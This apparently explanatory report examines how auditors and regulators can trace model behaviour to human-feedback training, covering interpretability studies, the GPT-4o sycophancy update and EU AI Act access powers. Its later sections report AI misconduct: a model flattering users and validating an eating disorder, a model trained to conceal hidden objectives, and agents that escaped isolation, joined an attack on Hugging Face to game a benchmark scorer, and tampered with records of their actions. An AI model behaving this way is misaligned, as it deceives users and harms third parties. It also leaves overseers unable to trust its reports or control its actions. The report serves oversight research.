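
In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO makes a model less toxic. They began with GPT-2 medium, an older pretrained model, and trained a probe on its activity using about 560,000 online comments. The probe recognised toxic comments with 94 per cent accuracy before any preference training. This is why the missing baseline in the previous study matters. They then found neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe. Many of these neurons made insults and swear words more likely.

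The DPO training used about 24,600 pairs of continuations, each with one ordinary and one toxic version. The model's average score from an automatic toxicity detector fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke abuse.

The toxic neurons were still there after training. Every set of weights pointed in almost the same direction as before, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means identical). Small changes across many layers had shifted the model's internal activity so that it triggered the toxic neurons less. To check this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of seven of these neurons by ten, which made them easier to trigger. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, so the training had bypassed the model's capacity for toxic output without removing it.

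If training has stopped the benefits assistant from writing hostile letters, an auditor who tests it only with queries may read 10,000 drafts without finding one, even though the model could still write them after a small change to its weights.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), with Lee as a co-author, later corrected part of this explanation. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. The researchers set the toxic neurons in each original model to their average activity after DPO and changed nothing else. If lower activity in these neurons fully explained DPO's effect, toxicity should have fallen as far as it did with DPO. In Llama 3.1 it fell from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO reduced it to 0.241. Across the four models, the toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5 and 24 per cent of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

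The rest of DPO's reduction in toxicity came from small shifts in neurons throughout the model. Between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons moved away from toxicity, and the others moved towards it. When Yang and colleagues patched the neurons that had moved away, they reproduced between 85 and 121 per cent of DPO's reduction, by their reported scores. The new explanation is better supported, but it involves more than half the neurons, so an auditor could not summarise it briefly for a tribunal, as she might have done with a handful of toxic neurons.

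The newer study also found that the weights had barely changed, so it does little to weaken the point about bypassing. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a growing body of research in which fine-tuning mainly adjusts existing mechanisms and adds few new capabilities. But neither toxicity study used human preferences. Software generated the toxic continuations, so the results concern preference training as a technique and don't show what human judgement adds.

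### Following one habit through several stages

Language models often give up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. For example, if a caseworker adds "I think this should be refused" to a valid claim, the model might refuse it. A common explanation is that human raters like agreement, and training on their choices teaches models to agree. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this explanation on multiple-choice questions in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They used two model families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, whose developers had published copies from successive stages of training, so they could follow the behavior through training.

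The researchers gave three finished models questions containing a misleading cue and replaced the activity of eight attention heads with those heads' activity on the same questions without the cue. This reversed between 69 and 92 per cent of the switches to the wrong answer. Doing the same with eight random heads reversed at most 8 per cent. In a larger model, the effect was spread over more heads.

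They then copied some of the pretrained model's weights for these heads into the finished model, which followed cues about as often as before. The tendency in those weights had evidently not come from later training. Most of the pretrained models already followed cues in plain text. Fine-tuning one of them on about 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a cue, was enough to make it follow them in a chat format too.

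Gupta and colleagues also found that the prompt format can distort comparisons between copies of a model from before and after training. When they tested every model in a chat format, four seemed to give in more often after training. But most of the pretrained models could hardly answer correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which both copies could handle, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four. An auditor who sends both copies of the benefits assistant the same chat-formatted claim could similarly blame the raters for a habit the model had before training.

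The last stage of training strengthened the habit in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out how, the researchers ran each copy with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. When the cue was a suggested answer, this closed 61 to 73 per cent of the gap between the copies. For example, if a suggestion raised the probability of the wrong answer by 20 percentage points in the earlier copy and 30 in the later one, closing 70 per cent of the gap would bring the earlier copy's increase to 27 points.

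This is strong evidence because the swap worked in both directions and in both model families. The first control test was less convincing, since some random sets of layers in Tulu-3 changed the result about as much as the chosen ones. Those sets apparently included another layer involved in the habit. The researchers ran new controls without that layer, and these changed the gap by less than 30 per cent in either direction. The heads also contributed only modestly to free-form answers, which resemble a refusal letter more than multiple-choice questions do.

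The clearest before-and-after result in these studies, from Gupta and colleagues, is about a training stage that used no human feedback. The stage rewarded answers that a program could verify.

### Recovering the objective from output probabilities

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, try to work out what a model has learned without examining its internal activity. For each possible next token, a model computes a raw score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. The researchers subtract one copy's logit from the other's:

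difference(v, x) = logit after training(v, x) − logit before training(v, x)

Here v is a possible next token and x is the text so far. With typical settings, they run both copies on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, they record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then find which tokens appear most often in these lists. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes, for example, may favour the word "cake" even in unrelated text.

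The researchers tried their method on a model that others had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. One belief was that reward models favour recipes that include chocolate, even where it makes no sense. In an earlier contest based on the same set of beliefs, some teams failed to uncover the hidden objective after tens of hours. The new method turned up tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and the names of several chemical elements. With multilingual texts, it also turned up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

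An auditor would still have to interpret the list. Kocher and colleagues could compare it with the 52 known beliefs, but an auditor who saw only "chocolate" would not know whether the model favored chocolate, avoided it or had been trained on many recipes. The list also contained words such as "for" and "in". The method counts only increases, so an auditor would need to reverse the subtraction to check whether the benefits assistant had learned to avoid the word "appeal".

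Like the probe that failed for Wen and colleagues, a method that works on a planted target may not work on the effects of real feedback, which rewards many overlapping qualities at once. Kocher and colleagues partly address this by mixing the fine-tuning documents with up to twice as much ordinary text. Their method still beat an older one, but they acknowledge that it needs testing in more varied settings.

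### What feature descriptions miss

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which seem well suited to auditors because their features come with descriptions in words. It compared probes that used these features with ordinary probes that read the internal activity directly, on 113 classification tasks such as recognising whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Giving a researcher the feature-based probes as an extra option slightly lowered average performance when data were plentiful and brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or unbalanced.

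The descriptions were sometimes wrong or incomplete. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", identified English text containing the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Another feature was described as representing researchers and scientific authors, but it responded to Italian subjects. If the auditor saw no activity in a feature labelled "foreign nationality" on the claimant's file, she could not conclude that the assistant had ignored the claimant's nationality.

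Comparing two copies of a model adds further difficulties. According to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), researchers cannot directly apply methods for finding features in one model to several versions of it. Crosscoders address this by learning a shared dictionary of features, but *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that training a crosscoder favours features common to both models, since these help to reconstruct the activity of both. A crosscoder may therefore miss the features an auditor is looking for, which are those that exist only after training.

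### Whether human feedback makes these methods work better

To show that human feedback makes models more transparent, researchers would have to be able to explain models trained on it better than models trained in other ways. They could test this by training two copies of one model, one on people's labels and the other on labels from another source, and comparing how well the same tools explain each copy. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) notes that interpretability studies rarely compare training objectives.

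The studies closest to this question compare training methods. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a base model with versions trained by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Sinha, Garg and colleagues come closer to measuring readability in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026). They applied six preference-training methods to three small models, using versions of the same dataset, and tested how well a probe could distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones.

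| Training method | How easily a probe could read the preference afterwards |
|---|---|
| KTO, GRPO | More easily |
| PPO, SimPO | About as easily |
| DPO, ORPO | Less easily in two of the three models |

PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most closely associated with RLHF, made little difference. KTO learns from responses marked individually as good or bad, while DPO learns from preferences between pairs of responses. People can provide either kind of label, yet the two methods had opposite effects in two of the models. This is evidence against a general rule that learning from preferences makes a model more readable. It doesn't isolate the effect of human judgement, because the comparison was between training methods rather than sources of preferences.

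Models that behaved better weren't always easier to read. After DPO, Llama 3.2 scored slightly higher on a conversation benchmark (6.45, up from 6.33), but its preferences had become harder to read. ORPO reduced the same model's score to 2.12, so the probe may have been reading a damaged model. The "before" copies had already gone through instruction tuning, so the study measures only the effect of further training. A probe that can read which of two letters raters would prefer doesn't show why the assistant refused the claim.

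An auditor can compare a model with an earlier copy if the developer trained it in stages and saved and shared that copy, whether or not the training used human feedback. Kocher and colleagues got results from models trained on artificial documents, on sequences of numbers and on another model's reasoning. The auditor could make the same comparison if the developer had fine-tuned the benefits assistant on 10,000 tribunal decisions without raters, but not if the developer had employed hundreds of raters and deleted the earlier copy or kept it private.

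Comparing copies of the model from before and after feedback training lets the auditor explain only what changed between them. Suppose the assistant had learned in pretraining to refuse short files. Both copies would refuse the claimant's file for the same reason, and subtracting one from the other would show nothing unusual. To find the cause, the auditor would have to intervene in the finished model while it processed that file, for example by patching in its activity on a longer version with the same facts.

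## What deployed systems have shown outsiders

Outsiders seldom get copies of a model from before and after training, especially for a system in everyday use, so they have to rely on what they can observe and what the developer tells them. In 2025, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT noticed a fault in an update, and the company explained how it thought the fault had arisen. In 2026, outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying records of an attack its AI agents had carried out. Such cases can show whether an inspection succeeded with a particular kind of access, but not how often it would. Both also involved conspicuous behaviour, so they are a poor guide to less noticeable faults, such as a benefits assistant that refuses slightly too many short files.

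### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that the model agreed with them on all kinds of prompts, even where, according to MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, an assistant would normally push back. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating it, which ChatGPT supplied.

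By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback but hardly described the training. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin". OpenAI published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

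During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's responses with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory (what ChatGPT stores about a user) and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. Memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

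Thumbs-up clicks were used in training as human judgements of the model's outputs, so the episode is a fair test of whether such judgements help people find the cause of a fault. The clicks were not preference labels, though, because users rated one response instead of choosing between two. The users were also ordinary customers rather than paid raters following instructions.

OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to the different signals. An invented example shows how a new signal can have the effect it describes. Suppose a caseworker asks the benefits assistant to check a refusal that is wrong. The assistant can write a blunt reply that points out the error or a flattering one that approves the refusal. The primary signal scores the blunt reply one point higher, and the clicks score the flattering reply one point higher. If the clicks have weight w and the primary signal has weight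 1 − w, the blunt reply leads by:

(1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w

The starting model writes each reply half the time, and the drift penalty τ is 0.5, as in the earlier examples.

| Weight of the clicks | Lead of the blunt reply | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 31% |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 60% |

Flattery more than doubles in the second row, even though the combined reward still favours the blunt reply. Each signal's scores are the same in every row, so an auditor with every click and every primary score could not predict the result without the weights.

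### Why OpenAI's tests did not stop the release

Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published specification for its models, the Model Spec, discourages it.

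The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model. Some said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and satisfied users, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

Users' approval in OpenAI's A/B tests was weaker evidence than it must have seemed. The tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the new training had already rewarded the model partly for getting approving clicks. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, counting their clicks again will make the flattering model look better. An auditor who reads in a supplier's file that caseworkers preferred the new version should therefore ask whether the same kind of feedback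 was used to train it.

The expert testers were more useful because they could describe a problem that nobody had decided to measure. OpenAI has since promised to give testers' impressions more weight, to treat behaviour problems as a possible reason to block a release, and to add tests for sycophancy.

### What users could establish without the training records

Users needed only black-box access to ChatGPT, and no knowledge of its training, to show that it was flattering people and validating harmful ideas. They sent prompts and shared the answers. Anyone could compare those answers with the Model Spec and see that they departed from it. OpenAI was watching users' feedback and its own internal signals that weekend, so the complaints probably contributed to the quick reversal.

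It was much less useful for finding the cause. MacStories says outside commentators, including Willison, suggested that a change to the system prompt might be responsible. This was sensible, since new instructions can change a model's behaviour without retraining. OpenAI changed the prompt as an emergency fix but did not name it as a cause in either post. However, OpenAI described its list of changes as incomplete, so outsiders could not rule out the suggestion.

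Testing more prompts might not have settled the matter, because someone who could only count flattering replies could not distinguish between some training histories. In the invented example, 31 per cent of replies are flattering when the clicks have a weight of 0.3. The share would be the same if OpenAI had used no clicks and the primary signal had favoured the blunt reply by only 0.4 points.

Comparing the old and new versions would have helped, but users could not always do so. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. After it restored the earlier version, people could no longer test the flattering one in ChatGPT. On OpenAI's forum, a user asked in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* when people would actually understand how the model differs from day to day. The refused claimant would have the same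 problem if the agency's supplier replaced the assistant before her appeal, because her expert could test the new model thoroughly and still learn nothing reliable about the one that drafted her refusal.

OpenAI was in a far better position because it knew which signals and data were new and how much each signal counted. It could also have retrained the model without the clicks to see whether the flattery disappeared. Neither post reports such an experiment, so OpenAI's explanation that the changes "may have played a part" is plausible but unconfirmed.

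Outsiders also had trouble working out what was new. In its first post, OpenAI described training its models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as if this were normal practice. In the second, it wrote that the April update had introduced an additional reward signal based on those clicks. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took this to be the first time OpenAI had added such a reward and considered it risky. The two posts are compatible if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in some other way, but readers could not check that.

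### Whether the human signal helped

Human feedback did make one explanation for flattery easier to think of. Most people know that others enjoy agreement, so they can see how rewarding approval might produce flattery. With an unfamiliar automatic score, no explanation would have been as obvious. This slightly supports Wang's argument, because the public could understand a part of the training that involved people.

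But the obvious explanation could still be wrong or incomplete. GPT-4o may already have had the habit before any feedback, like most of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, and OpenAI blamed a combination of changes. To measure how much the clicks contributed, someone would need access to the different versions of the model, or the means to train new ones.

OpenAI could identify the clicks as a possible cause because it had a record of what it had changed. That record would also have shown a new automatic reward. Like preference labels, the clicks don't include the reasons behind them. The company did not publish the clicks, the weights or the reward signals, so the public could not check its explanation.

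### Investigators who could read the agents' reasoning

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, examined what the agents had done and why, and reported the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

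OpenAI gave the outside reviewers far more access than ordinary users get. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' actions and unedited written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine researchers and could request further data. At first they had two days and a selection of about 285 transcripts. OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps, and they revised their report substantially. They took no payment, but OpenAI let them use an AI model for the analysis for free, a benefit they valued at about $400,000.

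The investigators concluded that most of the agents joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer of the ExploitGym benchmark worked. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given such tasks looked for other ways to make the scorer pass them. An AI model read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and sorted the reasons for joining that it found there. It could assign several reasons to one agent.

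| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to assign each agent one main reason, it assigned the scorer to about 60 per cent and solutions or records to about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely and warn that the two categories often overlap. They also found that agents often recognised the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

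This account of the agents' motives is much better than anyone could have produced by observing the attack. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on the agents' unedited reasoning, so it was probably more candid than text that graders had rewarded. The agents were very interested in falsifying the record of their actions, but apparently not in falsifying their reasoning. The investigators are unsure why, but suggest that OpenAI's training methods may be one reason.

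Still, the reasoning may be incomplete. An investigator could test how much an impossible task mattered by giving the same agent a solvable one and seeing whether it still joined the attack. The team had a rich record of what the agents wrote, but it could not run this test on the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved and wrote most of that record. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

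The investigators could not read most of that record themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent of the agents. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule that out. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had also tampered with the record of their own actions. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and they might have missed subtler ones.

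OpenAI also chose the dates under investigation, could remove any non-public information from the published report, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator.

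The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, which was its most important limitation for the question of human feedback. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers, but the investigators could not follow this up. We therefore don't know whether human feedback, automatic rewards or something else encouraged the behaviour.

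In the GPT-4o episode, the public was given an explanation of the training but not the records needed to check it. The investigators here had extensive records of behaviour but could not investigate the training. Either gap would be serious for the benefits claimant's expert, who might learn from the assistant's reasoning that it refused the claim because the file was short, but not whether raters had taught it to do so. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

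### What developers publish about raters and rewards

Most outsiders will never receive an invitation like METR's and have to start from what developers publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their main models. A company gets a point for each question it answers in enough detail. The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

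The fall from 58 exaggerates how much the companies' behaviour changed. Only nine of the questions stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also added four low-scoring companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without these four, the average would be about 49. But other figures suggest a real decline. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, and only 30 per cent of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent.

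Three of the questions are especially relevant to human feedback. For its five largest sources of new human-generated data, a company should disclose:

- what the sources are;
- what instructions it gave for producing the data;
- how it pays the workers, where they are and what protections they have.

These three questions belong to a group of 34 about the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power. Companies did worst on this group, with an average of 9.2 points and a median of 6. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero, so neither earned a point for any of the three questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored three points or fewer across all 34, and an auditor of their models would have had very little published material to work with.

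IBM scored 95 overall, the highest score in the index's history. The top scores in the three groups of questions were 34, 28 and 33, which add up to 95, so IBM must have had the top score in each group and answered all 34 questions about resources. Evidently a commercial developer can satisfy the three questions about human-generated data. But a company that earns these points has not necessarily published detailed instructions for raters. In describing the 2024 index, Wan and colleagues mention several companies that addressed human labour by stating that they had not used any.

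A developer could get a perfect score on the index and still withhold much of the feedback record from auditors. None of the 100 short definitions covers the reward model, the agreement between raters or how the developer handled their disagreements. Two others cover direct third-party access to the training data and the objective of each training stage, but a company could describe its objective as "maximise a learned reward" without letting anyone query the reward model.

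Publishing the weights does not fill this gap. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish theirs but scored below average on the index. A benefits agency might do better with a supplier that sells mainly to businesses. On questions about resources, the four such companies in the index scored on average about five times as many points as the other nine.

The scores cover the companies' main models as of May 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so they may not apply to newer ones. They can also miss changes between major releases. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It describes its safety testing for big launches in public documents called system cards, but it had treated the April update as fairly subtle. It has since promised to explain the known limitations of smaller updates too.

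### What raters could add

Data workers have helped to add their own working conditions to the list of things developers should disclose. Wan and colleagues trace the index's original labour questions to earlier research and reporting, including work by Gray and Suri (2019), Crawford (2021) and the journalists Hao and Seetharaman (2023). The index now covers workers' pay, location and protections as well as the instructions they receive. These facts can matter to auditors as well as to workers. For example, raters who are paid for each comparison have a reason to choose quickly, so an auditor should look for careless labels.

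Raters can tell an auditor things that a company's written instructions may not. A rater who compared pairs of letters refusing claims could say how long she had for each pair, whether a supervisor corrected her choices, and whether she ever saw the claim files. But she could not tell the auditor what information the reward model received or how the developer weighted the model's scores.

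## What regulators can demand

A regulator may be able to make a developer explain how it used the reward model, which a rater cannot tell an auditor. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended in July 2026, contains several such powers. The Act has no article on human feedback in training, so a regulator who wants preference labels, rater instructions or a reward model has to request them under a broader term, such as training data.

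The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks. An AI system is the product people use, such as the benefits assistant. The company that develops either one is its provider, and the benefits agency that uses the assistant is a deployer. Systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits count as high-risk, and their providers have the most duties. The assistant drafts the refusal and its reasons, so a supplier would find it difficult to argue that the tool only prepares a caseworker's decision and therefore falls outside this category.

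### Who can ask, and from when

If an AI company builds the benefits assistant on its own model, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, is solely responsible for supervising that company. A national regulator, called a market surveillance authority, still supervises the agency. If a separate supplier builds the assistant on another company's model, the national authority supervises the supplier too.

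| Provision | Who may ask | What they can get | Main conditions | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | National authority, or AI Office for systems it supervises | Technical file on a high-risk system | Reasoned request | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 74(12) | The same | Documentation and training, validation and testing data | Relevant and necessary for the regulator's task | 2 December 2027 in practice |
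| Article 74(13) | The same | Source code | Necessary, and other checks exhausted or insufficient | 2 December 2027 in practice |
| Article 53 and Annex XI | AI Office and national authorities | Technical file on a general-purpose model | Request | Duty since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 91 | Commission | Documents and further information about a general-purpose model | Needed to check compliance | 2 August 2026 |
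| Article 92 | Commission, or experts it appoints | Access to the general-purpose model itself | Information insufficient, or a systemic risk to investigate | 2 August 2026 |

The first three dates apply to systems like the benefits assistant. The Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026, partly because technical standards were late. Article 74 already applies, but a regulator can do little with its powers over high-risk systems until the duties on those systems begin. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, those duties begin on 2 August 2028.

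The claimant may have to wait even longer if the supplier put the assistant on the market before December 2027, because the high-risk duties then normally apply only once the supplier significantly changes the design. Suppliers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Until then, the supplier of an unchanged assistant may have no duty under these rules to keep a technical file that a regulator could request.

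### Written descriptions of the training

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents of the technical file on a high-risk system, including several entries relevant to human feedback. Where relevant, the provider must describe the training data, including their source, how it selected them and its "labelling procedures (e.g. for supervised learning)". It must also describe the steps it took to develop the system, its main design choices and what it designed the system to optimise for.

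The file must therefore describe the labelling procedure, though the provider does not have to include the labels. The annex mentions supervised learning only as an example, and a rater who records which of two letters is better is labelling data in any ordinary sense. Rater instructions are not on the list, but a labelling procedure is hard to describe properly without them. If a provider offers only a sentence such as "experienced caseworkers compared pairs of letters", a regulator should ask for the instructions.

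The reward model is relevant only to the question of what the system optimises for. The provider could truthfully answer that the system optimises for high scores from a model trained on caseworkers' choices. The regulator would then know that a reward model exists, but not whether it scores letters higher when they discourage appeals.

The supplier may also know little about the feedback training. Suppose it bought access to a finished language model and only wrote instructions for handling claims. Annex IV requires it to explain how it used, integrated or modified third-party systems, but the raters worked for the model's developer, perhaps two years earlier, and the supplier may never have seen their labels.

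The developer's own file should cover more of this. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) includes entries for the training methods and techniques, the key design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the developer designed the model to optimise for. RLHF is a training method, so a developer who used it could hardly leave it out. Using paid raters instead of AI feedback would presumably count as a key design choice.

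Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must also describe, where applicable, "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Alignment here means making a model behave as its developer intends, and RLHF is a standard way to do this. This is the closest the Act comes to naming human feedback. But the duty is again to describe the training, so a developer could comply without handing over any labels or the reward model.

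Documentation duties vary by model. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on the start of enforcement, reports that some open-source models are exempt from parts of these duties, but not models with systemic risk. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 also have a transition period until August 2027. A regulator therefore needs to know which model an assistant uses and when it was released before she can tell what documentation the model's developer must provide.

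### Getting the labels

Article 74(12) gives market surveillance authorities "full access" to the documentation behind a high-risk system and to the training, validation and testing data itself, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. They can ask for remote access, for example through a programming interface. A regulator could then analyse all 20,000 labelled pairs of letters using the kind of method Movva and colleagues developed.

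The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. Preference labels clearly count under direct preference optimisation, because the developer uses them to adjust the assistant's own weights. With a separate reward model, the developer uses the labels to adjust the reward model's weights, then uses that model's scores to adjust the assistant's. A provider could argue that the labels trained a different model, which it never put on the market.

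That argument looks weak, because the labels still shape the assistant's weights. If it succeeded, a provider could put its data out of regulators' reach just by training an extra model. There appears to be no ruling on this yet. Rater instructions are easier to demand, since they describe how the provider made the data, and a regulator could reasonably treat them as part of the documentation.

The article covers data "used for the development of high-risk AI systems", so access again depends on who collected the data. If the supplier's own caseworkers compared the letters, the national authority can ask the supplier for the caseworkers' choices. If the developer of the underlying model collected the labels, the authority may need help from the AI Office. *Article 75* allows it to request this help when it has made every appropriate effort to get information about the model and cannot finish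 its investigation without it. The AI Office then has at most 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant, so an authority that asks for labels might receive a summary.

Under Article 77 as the Parliament and Council amended it, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the market surveillance authority for information or documentation they need for their work. The authority must get it from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body that suspects discrimination by nationality could use this power to see the agency's test results. If the documents do not settle the matter, it can ask the authority to organise technical tests of the system. Those tests may be more useful than the labels for checking the claimant's suspicion, because they involve the assistant's actual decisions.

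### Getting the reward model

The reward model is the hardest part of the feedback record for regulators to access under Article 74, because it is neither a dataset nor, in the usual sense, source code.

A market surveillance authority can get source code under Article 74(13) if it needs the code to assess whether the system complies and if tests and checks based on the data and documentation have not been enough. Outsiders needed the code in the QuALITY experiment to discover that the reward model had never received the passages it was supposed to judge. A regulator who suspected something similar in the benefits assistant would have good reason to ask for the code, but she would first have to exhaust the other material or show that it was insufficient.

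A regulator cannot score a letter without the reward model's finished weights, and the code that trains the model does not contain them. Annex VII of the Act allows some independent assessors to examine "training and trained models", including their parameters. Since the lawmakers named parameters there, a provider could argue that "source code" does not include them. Those assessors would not examine the benefits assistant, because providers of such systems assess compliance themselves.

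The AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises. Since the Omnibus, it can order a company to provide access to its AI systems and explain them. It can also inspect business premises in the EU, examine and copy data "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored", and ask staff for explanations. A reward model on a company's server seems to count as such data if it is relevant to the inspection. An official could also ask the engineers how they weighted the model's scores against other rewards. Many AI developers keep their staff and computers outside the EU, but the AI Office can also inspect remotely.

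If a company does not comply with a formal decision, the AI Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or worldwide turnover. It can also order a company to keep the data and documents needed to check compliance. An auditor needs the copy of the assistant from before feedback training for the comparisons described earlier, and such an order could preserve it if the company has not already deleted it.

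### Examining the underlying model

For general-purpose models, the Commission starts with a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the request can cover the documentation and any additional information needed to show that the developer complies with its duties. It must state its purpose and a deadline. The Commission could ask for rater instructions, data on agreement between raters or a description of the reward model, as long as it can connect each to one of the developer's duties. That should be feasible for a model with systemic risk, because its developer has to assess and reduce risks that feedback training may affect.

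If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, spells out what access it can require. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, this may include:

- the source code and the model's weights;
- the computers that host the model;
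- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running;
- any level of access that the developer's employees have.

This is full white-box access. An expert needs the third item for activation patching. Outside evaluators rarely get anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, notes that developers typically let these evaluators only send inputs and read outputs.

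The regulation does not mention reward models. It gives the Commission access to the general-purpose model and the elements of it that are necessary for the evaluation, and a developer could argue that a reward model is a separate tool. But the regulation also expressly allows employee-level access, and the employees who train a model can presumably query its reward model. The regulation therefore probably lets the Commission ask for the reward model when the evaluation requires it. The Commission has to specify in its decision which components it wants, and it should name the reward model there to avoid a dispute.

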